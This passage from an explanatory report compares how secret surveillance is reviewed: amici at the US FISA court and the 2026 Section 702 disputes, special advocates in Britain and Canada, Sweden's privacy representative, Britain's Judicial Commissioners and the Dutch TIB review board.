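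The government can appeal when it loses but an amicus can't, so a mistake against the government is more likely to reach a higher court than a mistake in its favour. The judges can reduce this imbalance by referring legal questions to the Court of Review themselves. In 2016 the presiding judge, Thomas Hogan, referred the question of whether an order to record the numbers someone dials also covers digits they enter after the call connects, such as a bank account number. The Court of Review appointed Zwillinger to argue the question and sided with the government.

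An outside lawyer's argument in this court can have useful effects even if it loses. In 2015 Jeffress argued that the FBI's searches of Section 702 data for Americans' communications were unlawful. Section 702 surveillance targets foreigners abroad but also picks up their exchanges with Americans. Hogan disagreed but ordered the FBI to report certain cases in which agents looking for evidence of ordinary crimes had found and read information about Americans. In 2018, after outside lawyers had argued against the FBI's rules, another judge refused to accept them. He wanted the FBI to record which searches were for Americans and the reasons for them. The Court of Review agreed in 2019 that the FBI had to keep track of those searches.

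### Three requests that never reached an argument

The court rarely appoints amici. In 2017 it considered appointing an amicus for each of three government requests, but the government dropped or changed all three, and the court appointed none that year.

emptywheel's *Contrary to Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (2018) compared this with the Justice Department's own report for that year, which listed two withdrawn applications. The post inferred that two of the three requests probably sought the contents of communications, the most intrusive kind.

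In these episodes, the prospect of an opposing lawyer seems to have stopped three doubtful requests, as a good opponent should, with almost no work by the court. But by withdrawing the requests before anyone argued the question, the government also avoided a precedent that might have limited it later, and the public never learned what the agencies had wanted. As emptywheel notes, the government sometimes takes its wiretapping elsewhere when the court rejects a practice. It would help a lot to know what happened to each request afterwards, but the annual count doesn't include this.

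### More hearings, fewer arguments

In May 2020, after the Page report, the Senate voted 77 to 19 for an amendment by Mike Lee, a Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat. It would have made appointing an amicus the norm when an application involved, for example, a political candidate, a religious group or the press, and it would have given amici more access to information. The Justice Department opposed the amendment, and the bill containing it never became law.

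In April 2024, Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which requires the court to appoint an amicus for its annual review of the Section 702 rules unless it finds a reason not to. The presiding judge must also assign attorneys to scrutinize each application that targets an American and write an analysis of its weaknesses. The court's staff were already doing much the same work, so the second requirement may mostly protect an existing practice.

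The strongest evidence that the new rule helps comes from the vetting of foreigners who want to travel to the United States. RISAA let agencies use Section 702 data for this vetting, and the searches can turn up Americans' messages. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, credits an amicus with getting the court to limit what officials may disclose about Americans during the vetting. The post drew on a staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) that listed the mandatory amici among the 2024 reforms. This is only one example, but amici are meant to secure corrections of this kind.

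The Brennan Center thinks RISAA made the overall problem worse. The law requires the court to choose, where possible, amici who are expert in both privacy and intelligence collection. The Center expects this to favour former government officials, since few other people have worked on secret surveillance. In every type of case, RISAA also limits amici to the issues the court has identified.

The second restriction seems more harmful than the first. A former official may be an excellent critic, and someone with no experience of intelligence work may not know what to ask. But if an amicus may address only the issues the judge has already noticed, nobody is there to find the ones the judge missed. A judge can avoid this by defining the issues broadly, so a lot depends on the wording of each appointment order.

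### Delay, leaks and candour

Officials have objected to outside lawyers partly because they take time. An agency following a terrorism suspect may need an order within hours, and most applications raise no new legal question. But in an emergency, the attorney general can already approve surveillance at once and apply to the court within seven days. Delay is an even weaker objection in long-running programmes. The government renewed the telephone-records orders for seven years, which left plenty of time for an outside lawyer to argue against them.

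The workload has also shrunk, to about five applications a week in 2025. A small office of full-time advocates could probably read all of them now.

Every extra person who reads a secret file could also leak it, but amici need clearance, and there are very few of them compared with the people in the agencies who can read the same material. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA files in 2013, worked for an agency contractor, and nobody has publicly accused an amicus of leaking.

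John Bates, a former presiding judge of the court, set out the most interesting objection for the judiciary in *Comments of the Judiciary on Proposals Regarding the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2014). He worried that agencies would become less willing to share sensitive or damaging information with the court if a permanent opponent would read it too, which might leave the court with fewer facts than it receives now.

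The Page applications show that the duty of candour can fail badly when no opposing lawyer is present. But Bates's worry has some basis. The court learned about the alert list in 2009 because government lawyers reported it. If they had expected an advocate to use every admission against them, they might have delayed the report or worded it more carefully. One way to limit this risk is to punish concealment much more severely than error, so that reporting a problem early is always the safer choice.

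Bates also pointed out that an outside lawyer who can't speak to the target or investigate independently won't help the court much with the facts. Advocates of reform should probably take this more seriously. In Page's case, an amicus might have argued that Steele's reports were too thin to justify surveillance, but wouldn't have known about Page's contact with the other agency or the informant's recording.

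An amicus can make the best case for a narrower reading of the law and ask the court to demand records that may later expose factual problems. But the court may reject even the legal arguments. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, it has rejected the argument that searching Section 702 data for an American's messages generally needs a warrant. The Second Circuit gave that argument some support in 2019, in an ordinary criminal case where defence lawyers could argue the point. After the case returned to the trial court, the judge held that such searches do require a warrant, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* explains. The surveillance court had heard Jeffress's objections in 2015, so one-sided hearings can't fully explain the disagreement.

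### Searches that left no record

The records the court required in 2018 let outsiders count the FBI's searches for Americans. The published number fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a report on the news site anoni.net. But these figures include only what agencies log as searches.

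An FBI tool called the Advanced Filter Function got around this. It let analysts choose a case file or a facility from a menu and then read the messages of people who had been in contact with foreign targets. The FBI treated this as sorting results it already had, but Justice Department reviewers concluded in 2024 that it was a new search of the raw data, and the FBI turned the tool off. The government didn't have enough records to determine whether those searches had followed the rules, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The government's own lawyers brought the problem to light, as they had with the alert list in 2009.

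On 17 March 2026 the court renewed the annual certifications, which set out what the government may collect under Section 702, but objected to filters that agencies were still using. The opinion is secret, and the public learned of the ruling only when the *New York Times* reported on it in April. The court reportedly treated narrowing results to one American as a search, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The Brennan Center, citing press reports, describes a second FBI filter similar to the one the FBI had turned off, and comparable tools at the NSA and CIA. A person familiar with the matter told the *Washington Post* that the agencies didn't consider using these features to be searching. The Daily Herald reprinted the article as *Powerful surveillance program faces obstacles as renewal deadline looms*.

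Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told the *Post* that the court's objection was a sign that oversight was working. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues the opposite in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (2026). He writes that agencies could read Americans' messages without triggering an audit or adding to the annual count, while officials told Congress that compliance was nearly perfect.

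Gerstell has a point, because the court did find the problem and, if the reports are right, required a fix. But the searches had already bypassed the checks that Congress thought it had strengthened in 2024, and collection continued. It's also unclear whether the amicus system deserves credit. RISAA generally requires an amicus in the annual review, so one probably took part, but only the opinion could show whether the amicus, the judge or the government first raised the issue of the filters.

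Using the filters sometimes left no log entry, which also complicates a comparison in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a pseudonymous newsletter by Locke Step. The newsletter argues that the inspector general could count the errors about Page because officials had sworn to a written application, whereas a search for an American leaves only a log entry.

### An opinion that the public still can't read

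The USA FREEDOM Act was supposed to prevent this kind of secrecy. The U.S. Code's *Declassification of significant decisions, orders, and opinions* requires the Director of National Intelligence to review every significant legal opinion from the court and publish as much of it as possible. If secrecy is necessary, the government can publish a summary of the legal conclusions instead. Publication gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes that nobody raised at the hearing. But the court can't declassify its own opinions, so it relies on the executive to release even those that criticize the executive's conduct.

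The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Mark Warner, tried to speed up publication by writing to the Director of National Intelligence and the acting attorney general on 30 April. They expected the opinion to be published within fifteen days, so that it would be public when senators debated the renewal of Section 702. Senator Ron Wyden's office published their letter in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*. The opinion was not published. On 3 June, Wyden (2026) told colleagues that it described "serious abuses" and pointed them to a classified letter they could read in a secure Senate office.

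Congress had some information, because the Justice Department had given it the opinion in April and senators could read Wyden's letter. But senators couldn't discuss the details in public, and privacy groups couldn't use them to argue for a specific change.

Critics say the government missed its legal deadline on 13 September, 180 days after the ruling. The exact date is debatable, because the statute counts 180 days from the start of the declassification review. But Cotton and Warner's letter described the review as already under way on 30 April, so the deadline was 27 October at the latest, and the government missed that date too. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, had told senators in July that he expected to publish before the deadline, according to IBTimes UK. Wyden and his fellow Democrat Adam Schiff asked to be given, by 6 November, the names of the officials responsible for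 the delay. On 24 November EPIC sued for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act, because the intelligence director's office hadn't answered its October request.

Wyden has separately warned about another secret interpretation of Section 702, which may be at least as important. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that it comes from a different classified opinion. The public may therefore still not know how the court interprets the law even if EPIC wins.

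Section 702 itself lapsed on 12 June, the day after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Democrats had refused to extend the law while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting Director of National Intelligence, and many members of both parties wanted a warrant requirement. The lapse wasn't a response to the court's ruling.

The lapse hardly affected the surveillance. Orders already in force remain valid until they expire, under a clause that Laperruque quotes in *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms* (2026). The March approval therefore lets agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in July, testified in November that collection had not fallen substantially, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal because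 communications companies might stop cooperating.

By early December 2026 Congress hadn't renewed the law, and the government hadn't released the opinion. Supporters of renewal hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Warner said adding it to a larger bill was the only way to get it through that year, while Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, doubted it would pass in time. More than two dozen civil liberties groups opposed the plan because lawmakers might never get a separate vote on warrants. If the plan succeeds, Congress could renew the programme before the public has read the ruling that keeps it running.

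## Security-cleared advocates in closed hearings in Britain, Canada and Sweden

An amicus in the US surveillance court never speaks to the person the government wants to monitor. Britain and Canada also hold secret hearings, but the person involved knows they are in a legal dispute with the government. Because that person is excluded from the hearing and can't see all the evidence, a security-cleared special advocate argues for them. In Sweden's surveillance court, a judge or lawyer argues for the privacy of individuals in general and has no client.

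Britain got the idea of special advocates partly from Canada. In *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found that people facing deportation from Britain on national security grounds had no proper way to challenge secret evidence. The court mentioned Canada's use of security-cleared lawyers as a better method, and Britain introduced them the following year.

### One British case from appointment to judgment

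A closed material procedure lets the government use evidence in court without showing it to the other side. The special advocate is meant to reduce the unfairness this causes, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021). Until 2013, judges in ordinary civil claims normally had to exclude secret documents, so neither side could use them. The Justice and Security Act 2013 allowed closed procedures in these claims too.

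Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, reviewed the Act's first five years in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). In one case he examined for the report, the Campaign Against Arms Trade challenged Britain's licences for arms exports to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen. Ministers were supposed to refuse a licence if there was a clear risk that the weapons might be used in serious violations of the laws of war. Some of the evidence about that risk was secret.

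In a case like this, a judge must first declare that the parties can use closed material. Judges have refused very few of these requests. The Attorney General, who is also the government's chief legal adviser, then appoints the special advocate. Officials may check whether the advocate has already read secret files that would make it risky to talk to this client. If not, the advocate can speak freely with the excluded side and its ordinary lawyers until the secret file arrives, though none of them yet knows what is in it.

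Once the advocate has the file, free contact ends, because even a simple question could give away a secret. Suppose the file says that a man attended a meeting in Leeds on 3 March. If the advocate asks him where he was that day, he may work out that someone at the meeting was an informant. He can still write to the advocate, but the advocate can only acknowledge the letter unless the court permits a fuller reply. The government normally sees the proposed message first and can object. Ministers had promised to try to answer procedural requests within 24 hours. The advocates told Ouseley that the government missed this target and that their input often arrived after the deadline.

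The advocate now argues that the excluded side should see more of the file, or at least a summary, and tests whatever stays secret by questioning witnesses and pointing out weaknesses to the judge. In *Re T*, a family case, the judge estimated that about 90% of the withheld material reached the parties after special advocates challenged it, according to *Closed material procedures in English family law* (2017). The advocates then cross-examined witnesses about the rest. Most of the withheld material evidently didn't need to be secret, though one case can't show how often governments withhold too much.

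Advocates also need to see the material behind an official's conclusions. In a challenge reported in Counsel's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Special Immigration Appeals Commission*, the court made the Home Secretary give them the material an official had used to justify an assessment. Without it, they would have had to take the assessment on trust.

In the arms case, the High Court ruled against the campaigners in 2017, in one open judgment and one closed. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2019 because ministers had not tried to decide whether earlier Saudi-led attacks had broken the laws of war. Courts normally presume that officials have done their work properly, and Ouseley concluded that the campaigners overcame this presumption because of the closed material, which they had never read. But the ruling only required ministers to reconsider, and they resumed granting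 licences in 2020.

### How much the excluded person has to know

A special advocate can't ask the man in the Leeds example for an alibi, but the man could offer one if the government told him about the allegation. The European Court of Human Rights addressed this problem in *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), a case brought by foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Court ruled that special advocates could help, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give them useful instructions.

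The Court then examined the evidence against each man. The government had told some of them the dates and places of meetings with named suspects, and they could try to answer these allegations. It had accused two others of raising money for terrorist groups but kept secret the evidence connecting the money to terrorism. The Court found the hearings unfair to these two men, and to two more who had received only general allegations that they belonged to extremist groups.

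Four months later, Britain's highest court applied the rule to control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. In 2011 it declined to apply the rule to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and sued for discrimination. So the right to know the outline of the secret case depends on what is at stake. Where the rule applies, the government can still keep its evidence secret, but it then has to drop the allegation or concede the point.

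### What the advocates and the official reviewer found

Ouseley thought the Act was broadly working as Parliament had intended, and that judges had allowed closed procedures only where secret evidence was central. He also called support for special advocates "a major issue". Their training had almost stopped during the five years he reviewed, and their support office struggled to recruit lawyers, partly because candidates didn't want to go through vetting. To read secret files, advocates in Northern Ireland depended on space provided by government bodies, including the police, whom claimants sometimes sue.

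Ministers had also promised a searchable database of summaries of closed judgments, so that advocates could find useful precedents. An early version existed in 2012 but fell out of use. Ouseley found a library of paper copies of closed judgments in a secure room at the Royal Courts of Justice, but no special advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used it.

The two sides blamed each other for late disclosure. The advocates said that government lawyers tended to withhold whole documents at first and wait for someone to suggest what could be released. Information therefore reached the excluded person after the advocate could no longer discuss it freely. The government complained that advocates were sending more and more messages meant to open up secret material. Ouseley said he couldn't tell who was at fault and recommended clearer court guidance. Judges were still working out some of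 the basics in 2026, when the High Court had to address, in *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan*, what test applies when special advocates ask to move secret material into the open case.

Calling evidence is harder still. Special advocates may call witnesses, but in 2011 they told the government that they had no practical ability to do so. An advocate who doubts an intelligence assessment would need an expert who has clearance, understands the subject and doesn't work for the government. Very few such experts exist. The advocate can therefore show that the government's evidence is weak, but can rarely offer the judge a different account of what happened.

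Some people told Ouseley that judges were too ready to accept the government's reasons for secrecy. He dismissed this as the impression of advocates who had lost their arguments. Losing lawyers do tend to think the judge was wrong, but *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021) points out that special advocates are the only people outside government, apart from judges, with first-hand experience of these hearings. So it's hard to see who could provide better evidence. Officials had also objected to the advocates discussing the procedures more widely in public.

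Ouseley expanded on one of their concerns, about how damages claims were settled. In the claims he reviewed, the government had never defended a case all the way to trial. It usually settled after the argument about disclosure had finished but before it had to hand anything over. By then the government and the special advocate knew how strong the secret evidence was, while the claimant had to accept or reject an offer without knowing. Ouseley wanted special advocates to attend settlement talks and to be able to give claimants general advice.

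The government was slow to commission, publish and answer Ouseley's review. *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024) reports that the review should have begun soon after June 2018, but ministers didn't commission it until February 2021 and published it in November 2022. In spring 2024, 25 special advocates told the Attorney General that they would take no new cases until the problems were fixed. An article reposted by The Pensive Quill (2024) says the government replied to the review the following month. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) wrote that he would return only when the government had carried out Ouseley's recommendations, because he had heard many promises before. The boycott gave the advocates some leverage, but it risked leaving people excluded from closed hearings with nobody to argue for them.

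### Canada's security certificates before and after special advocates

In Canada, two ministers can sign a security certificate declaring a non-citizen a threat. A Federal Court judge then decides whether the certificate is reasonable, and if it is, the government can deport the person. Until 2008 the judge heard the secret evidence from the government alone.

The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously found this unconstitutional in *Charkaoui v. Canada* (2007). It reasoned that even a careful judge can't make up for the lack of an informed opponent, because the judge depends on what the ministers choose to present. It gave Parliament a year to fix the law and mentioned British special advocates as one option. Parliament created Canadian special advocates in February 2008. They can challenge the secrecy and the reliability of the evidence, but once they have seen it, they need the judge's permission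 to talk to the person concerned.

That June, the Supreme Court issued a second *Charkaoui* ruling that may have mattered almost as much. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) had been destroying its original notes after summarizing them. The Court required CSIS to keep the notes and give them to the judge and the special advocates, who could then compare them with the summaries.

The government issued new certificates against five men under the 2008 law. Judges had already upheld earlier certificates against four of them in one-sided hearings, which allows a rough comparison. With special advocates taking part, judges upheld the new certificates against Mohamed Harkat and Mohammad Mahjoub but rejected those against Hassan Almrei and Mahmoud Jaballah. The case against the fifth man, Adil Charkaoui, collapsed in 2009 when the government withdrew evidence instead of disclosing it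 to him.

So two of the four certificates failed on the second attempt, which fits the Supreme Court's view that a judge alone had been missing things. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the advocates, because the judges were different, years had passed, and the second *Charkaoui* ruling had given everyone a fuller file.

Harkat's case also shows that advocates may not discover what the government has withheld. In 2009 the government admitted that it had failed to disclose information about an informant's lie-detector test. In response, the judge gave the special advocates the informant's file. They could then use it, but nobody outside the government could have known what was missing from the evidence.

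### How the Canadian court learned that CSIS had misled it

CSIS also needs warrants from the Federal Court for intrusive surveillance. The target doesn't know about the application, so a special advocate would have nobody to represent. The judge can appoint an amicus instead. CSIS has a duty of candour to the court, and the court has repeatedly found that CSIS broke it.

The first of these rulings followed from a recommendation in another watchdog's report. In 2009 Justice Richard Mosley had approved the interception of two Canadians' communications with help from Canada's electronic spy agency, then called CSEC. Robert Décary, the commissioner who reviewed CSEC's work, recommended in his 2013 annual report that the court receive more evidence about that help. The recommendation, which HuffPost Canada called cryptic, caught Mosley's attention. He ordered both agencies to explain it and appointed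 Gordon Cameron, a special advocate, as amicus.

CSIS hadn't told Mosley that it might ask agencies in allied countries to do some of the intercepting. He called this a deliberate decision to keep the court in the dark, and an appeal court agreed, according to Global News' *Appeal court upholds ruling CSIS kept judge in the dark*.

In 2016 Justice Simon Noël found another breach. For about ten years, CSIS had kept data about people who weren't its targets without properly informing the court. CSIS's review committee had flagged the practice in a report.

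Noël uncovered the next problem himself by asking questions about a warrant application. According to the Federal Court's *Canadian Security Intelligence Services Act (Re)* (2020), CSIS had paid less than $25,000 over a few years to someone it knew was facilitating or carrying out terrorism. CSIS went ahead even though its lawyers had concluded that it was probably breaking the law, then used the resulting information in warrant applications without mentioning the legal problem. It later told the court about at least two other affected applications and six more cases of possible illegality.

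Justice Patrick Gleeson put much of the blame on how CSIS and the Justice Department worked. The people preparing warrant applications couldn't easily get some of the relevant information. Any duty of candour has this weakness, since an honest official can't disclose what colleagues have filed elsewhere. Gleeson called for an outside review. He also held that judges could cancel a warrant after discovering such a problem, but didn't have to exclude illegally collected information automatically. They could weigh the seriousness of the illegality against fairness and the public interest.

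The Federal Court of Appeal recorded that the Attorney General's lawyers conceded the breach on appeal. In 2021 another judge found a similar failure in applications from 2018 and blamed "institutional and systemic negligence", according to paNOW's *Canada's spy service once again admonished by court over duty of candour* (2021).

No opposing lawyer seems to have found the problem first in any of these cases. The court learned of two problems through bodies that inspect the agencies' files after the fact, and of one because a judge asked a good question. Amici helped examine the 2013 and 2020 problems only after the court knew something was wrong.

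CSIS suspended some activities in January 2019, and that June Parliament responded to the illegal payments with a law that let designated employees commit certain offences while gathering intelligence, according to Public Safety Canada's *CSIS Federal Court Decision (En Banc)* (2020). Canada's newer watchdog, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, later checked operations from 2022 and 2023. It found that some employees may have committed offences without the required designation, according to Bronskill's *Watchdog finds problems with spy service's use of legal authority* (2026). CSIS had also failed to send the watchdog some of the notifications the law requires. Inspectors can find a lot that a judge can't, but they too rely partly on agencies to report their own conduct.

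The watchdog has also found that CSIS used a new collection technology without first notifying the court. Castanet's *CSIS lacked proper policies, procedures to manage new secret technology* reports that CSIS had wrongly described the technology as an extension of something it already had. An amicus might well have questioned that description, but only if someone had told the court about the technology.

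### Sweden's representative without a client

Sweden's signals intelligence agency needs a permit from the Foreign Intelligence Court before it can intercept communications crossing the border. A privacy protection representative reads the case file, attends the hearing and may comment. The government appoints representatives for four years, and they must be attorneys or current or former permanent judges. The court can go ahead without a representative only if waiting would severely damage the purpose of the application. Permits last up to six months, and the court must re-examine the case before extending them.

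Swedish judges therefore hear from someone other than the agency even if they haven't noticed a difficult legal question, whereas American judges often have to notice one first. But the representative can't appeal, and can't report suspected irregularities to the bodies that supervise the agency. The restriction on reporting is odd, because someone who sees one application after another is in a good position to notice when the agency's account changes.

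Centrum för rättvisa, a Swedish foundation that litigates for individual rights, challenged the whole system. In 2018 a panel of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. The panel acknowledged the limits on the representative's powers but thought that the representative's presence at the hearings partly made up for the secrecy, according to a summary of the court's *Centrum for rattvisa v. Sweden*.

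In 2021, the Court's Grand Chamber disagreed with the overall result and held by 15 votes to 2 that Sweden had violated the right to privacy (European Court of Human Rights, *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse*, 2021). Most of the problems it found were outside the courtroom. Sweden had no clear rule for destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, and officials didn't have to consider people's privacy before sending intelligence abroad.

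In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights also criticized the Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate, which inspects the agency's work afterwards. The Inspectorate gives the agency access to the communications cables covered by a permit and then checks how it uses them, so it is partly reviewing an operation it took part in. People who complained also didn't get reasoned decisions. The Grand Chamber largely accepted the Foreign Intelligence Court as a safeguard, but it assessed the system's design and had no figures on how often the representative's comments changed a permit.

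### Whom the advocate speaks for

These lawyers all read secret files and argue before judges, but what they can find out depends a lot on whom they represent.

| Role | Speaks for | Takes part | Facts from outside the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special advocate in Britain, or in a Canadian certificate case | The excluded person | When the court considers secret evidence against that person | Whatever the person can provide, mostly before the advocate has read the file |
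| Amicus in a Canadian warrant case | Nobody; meets the court's need for argument | When a judge appoints one | Normally none |
| Swedish privacy representative | Individuals' privacy in general | In all but the most urgent hearings | None |

Only the special advocate has a source of facts outside the government's control, and that source is useful only if the person knows roughly what the allegations are. So without the rule in *A and Others*, the special advocate is in much the same position as the Swedish representative and can mainly test whether the government's evidence supports its conclusions.

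Warrant hearings can't follow the special advocate model, and the Swedish arrangement seems better for them than relying on a judge to recognise when an amicus is needed. In 2009 JUSTICE, a British law reform group, proposed replacing special advocates with public interest advocates, a model closer to Sweden's, in disputes over whether the government could withhold documents. But the Canadian cases suggest that a permanent representative would still miss most omissions unless inspectors with access to the agency's files could tell the court what they found. Sweden could make its representatives more effective by letting them pass their suspicions to such inspectors.

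Special advocates could also become inspectors. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Craig Forcese, a Canadian law professor, recommended them as staff for a parliamentary oversight committee because they were the only experts outside government who had really seen how the security services work. Many of them have also spent years arguing against those services, and they already have clearance.

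## Prior review of spying warrants in Britain and the Netherlands

Canada's Federal Court learned of two breaches by its spy service because watchdogs had read the agencies' files. Britain combines approval and inspection in one office, so the judges who approve warrants work alongside people who can search its spy agencies' files. The Netherlands splits approval and inspection between two bodies, but gives a technical expert a vote on whether to approve. In Britain and the Netherlands, a minister usually agrees to the spying first, and it normally can't begin until the independent reviewers approve the minister's decision.

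The Dutch reviewers turned down 4.5% of requests in 2025, while British judges turned down about 0.2% in 2024. As with the American court, these rates don't show which reviewers read the files more carefully, but both bodies publish enough detail to explain part of the gap.

### How the British double lock works

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency that wants to intercept someone's calls or hack a phone applies to a senior minister. If the minister agrees, the warrant goes to a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge. Officials call this the double lock. For police hacking, a chief constable takes the minister's place.

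The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions that the warrant is necessary and that the intrusion is proportionate to the aim. The act requires commissioners to apply the principles that courts use in judicial review. In such a review, a court checks whether the official applied the right legal test, considered the relevant facts and reached a conclusion the law allows, rather than making the decision afresh. While Parliament was debating the act, critics worried that commissioners would only check that the minister hadn't been irrational.

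Suppose a minister agrees to hack a company's mail server to read one suspect's messages, which would also expose those of 400 colleagues. Under the loosest test, the commissioner would approve unless no reasonable minister could have agreed. Under a stricter test, the commissioner would ask whether the likely intelligence justified intruding on 400 other people. The commissioners chose the stricter test in their 2018 guidance because they thought the looser one wouldn't be an independent safeguard. They still work from the minister's reasons and the agency's file.

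A judicial commissioner who refuses to approve a warrant must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the other commissioners, to decide instead. Urgent warrants take effect immediately, and a commissioner reviews them within three working days. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), 264 of that year's 3,058 interception warrants were urgent, as were 565 of its 3,028 targeted hacking warrants (almost one in five).

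### Who appoints, pays and informs the commissioners

The prime minister can renew the commissioners' three-year terms. Three commissioners received another term in spring 2025, according to a newsletter from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO, 2025). Removing a commissioner mid-term generally takes a vote in both Houses of Parliament, so a prime minister who disliked a commissioner's rulings would find it easier to wait for the term to end. The possibility of not being renewed may not put much pressure on the commissioners, because many are retired judges with no career to protect.

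The government may also have influence through funding. The Home Secretary signs MI5's warrants and sets the budget of IPCO, the office that reviews them. IPCO got £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before. In October 2024 it had reduced the number of commissioners from 15 to 13 and the days each one works from 90 to 80 a year, which together cut their total working time by 23%. IPCO expected no loss of service on authorizations, but warned that more budget cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

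Commissioners can ask IPCO's lawyers and inspectors for help. They can also consult its Technology Advisory Panel, whose members come from universities, government and industry. The panel advises on new technology and on ways to use surveillance powers with less intrusion, but its members don't vote on warrants. In 2024 they joined inspections at MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and several police bodies.

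IPCO can compel the bodies it oversees to hand over documents. After an inspection in November 2023, it asked the Foreign Office for papers that some applications had cited. The Foreign Secretary refused in July 2024, saying the papers were outside IPCO's remit. No public authority had ever refused the Investigatory Powers Commissioner a document before. After a change of government, the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, formally demanded the papers from the new Foreign Secretary and got them that September, ten months after the inspection.

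IPCO has also changed what applicants must tell the judges. An agreement with the United States lets British agencies get data directly from American technology companies, some of which hold years of old messages. MI5 argued that a judge had to consider only whether to target a person, not how much data a particular account would produce. IPCO disagreed and required every agency using the agreement to state the period of stored data it wanted.

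### Thirteen refusals

The commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024. Eight were for targeted hacking, three were requests to keep material covered by lawyer-client confidentiality, one was for interception, and one was for a class of bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of data mostly about people of no interest to the agencies. The main types of application that commissioners could refuse totalled about 7,200, so they refused 0.18%. They had refused few in earlier years too, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025).

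In another 93 cases the commissioners asked for more information before deciding. They approved most of these after the applicant answered their questions or revised the application.

IPCO staff, rather than judges, decide most requests for communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and where. In 2024 they made 320,539 decisions and rejected only 65 requests outright. But they sent 29,129 back for more work, most often because the applicant hadn't shown that the data was necessary. The refusal rate was 9% if returned requests count as refusals and 0.02% if they don't.

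Commissioners approved all 80 warrants for bulk interception, bulk hacking and bulk collection of communications data. Each bulk warrant lists the "operational purposes" for which analysts may examine the material, and in the vast majority of warrants the agencies rely on the full range of purposes. A purpose that appears on almost every warrant does little to limit what analysts can look for. IPCO has been discussing with the government whether the list should be more specific.

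### A Dutch board with a technical member

The Dutch Review Board for the Use of Powers (TIB) started work in 2018. It reviews requests from the civilian intelligence service (AIVD) and its military counterpart (MIVD). Two of its three members have long experience as judges, and the third is a technical expert. The lower house of parliament nominates them for six-year terms, twice as long as a British commissioner's, and they can be reappointed once.

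The board had 17 people at the end of 2025 and a budget of €2.15 million that year. The money comes from the prime minister's department, while the ministers of the interior and defence approve the services' requests.

After a minister has agreed, the board asks whether:

- the service needs to use the power,
- the harm is proportionate to the aim,
- a less intrusive method would work,
- the service has targeted it as narrowly as possible, and
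- the request meets the law's formal requirements.

If the answer to any of these is no, the board rules the minister's permission unlawful and the service can't go ahead. Permissions usually last three months, so the board may see the same operation many times. If a service used the method within the past year, it has to describe what the method produced, which gives the board some of the feedback that reviewers of secret surveillance usually lack.

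The TIB has used that feedback to question the tapping of internet cables, which mostly collects data about people the services aren't investigating. In its report for 2025, it accepted that the method could be useful, but wrote that the useful intelligence so far didn't seem to justify the amount of data collected. It said it considers this when a service asks for a renewal.

In an emergency, a minister can give permission orally and the service can start at once. The board then reviews the decision, and the service may have to destroy everything it collected if the permission was unlawful. The services used this procedure for 2.9% of requests in 2025, down from 5.7% in 2023.

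TIB (2025) reported 4,445 decisions in 2024, over 30% more than the year before. The board ruled 159 of those requests (3.6%) unlawful, according to Security Management's *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten*, an article on a Dutch trade site. In 2025 it ruled 206 of 4,615 (4.5%) unlawful.

More than half of the 2025 refusals were at least partly about proportionality. The services often wanted to use their powers on people or companies that posed no threat themselves but might have information about someone who did. The board allows this in some circumstances, though not on the scale the services wanted.

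### A hacking request without its risks

A refusal in 2025 shows how technical knowledge can help the board review requests. The MIVD asked to use its hacking power but didn't describe the specific technical risks. Hacking a computer can, for example, make it crash or leave a weakness that another attacker could use. The board knew from its own work that the MIVD could have described some known risks. It refused the request because, without that description, neither the minister nor the board could judge whether the hack was proportionate.

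A reviewer without that knowledge might not have noticed the omission, just as the judges in the Carter Page case couldn't see what the FBI had left out. The Dutch board doesn't say who noticed the omission, but it may have been the technical member or one of the technical advisers on its staff.

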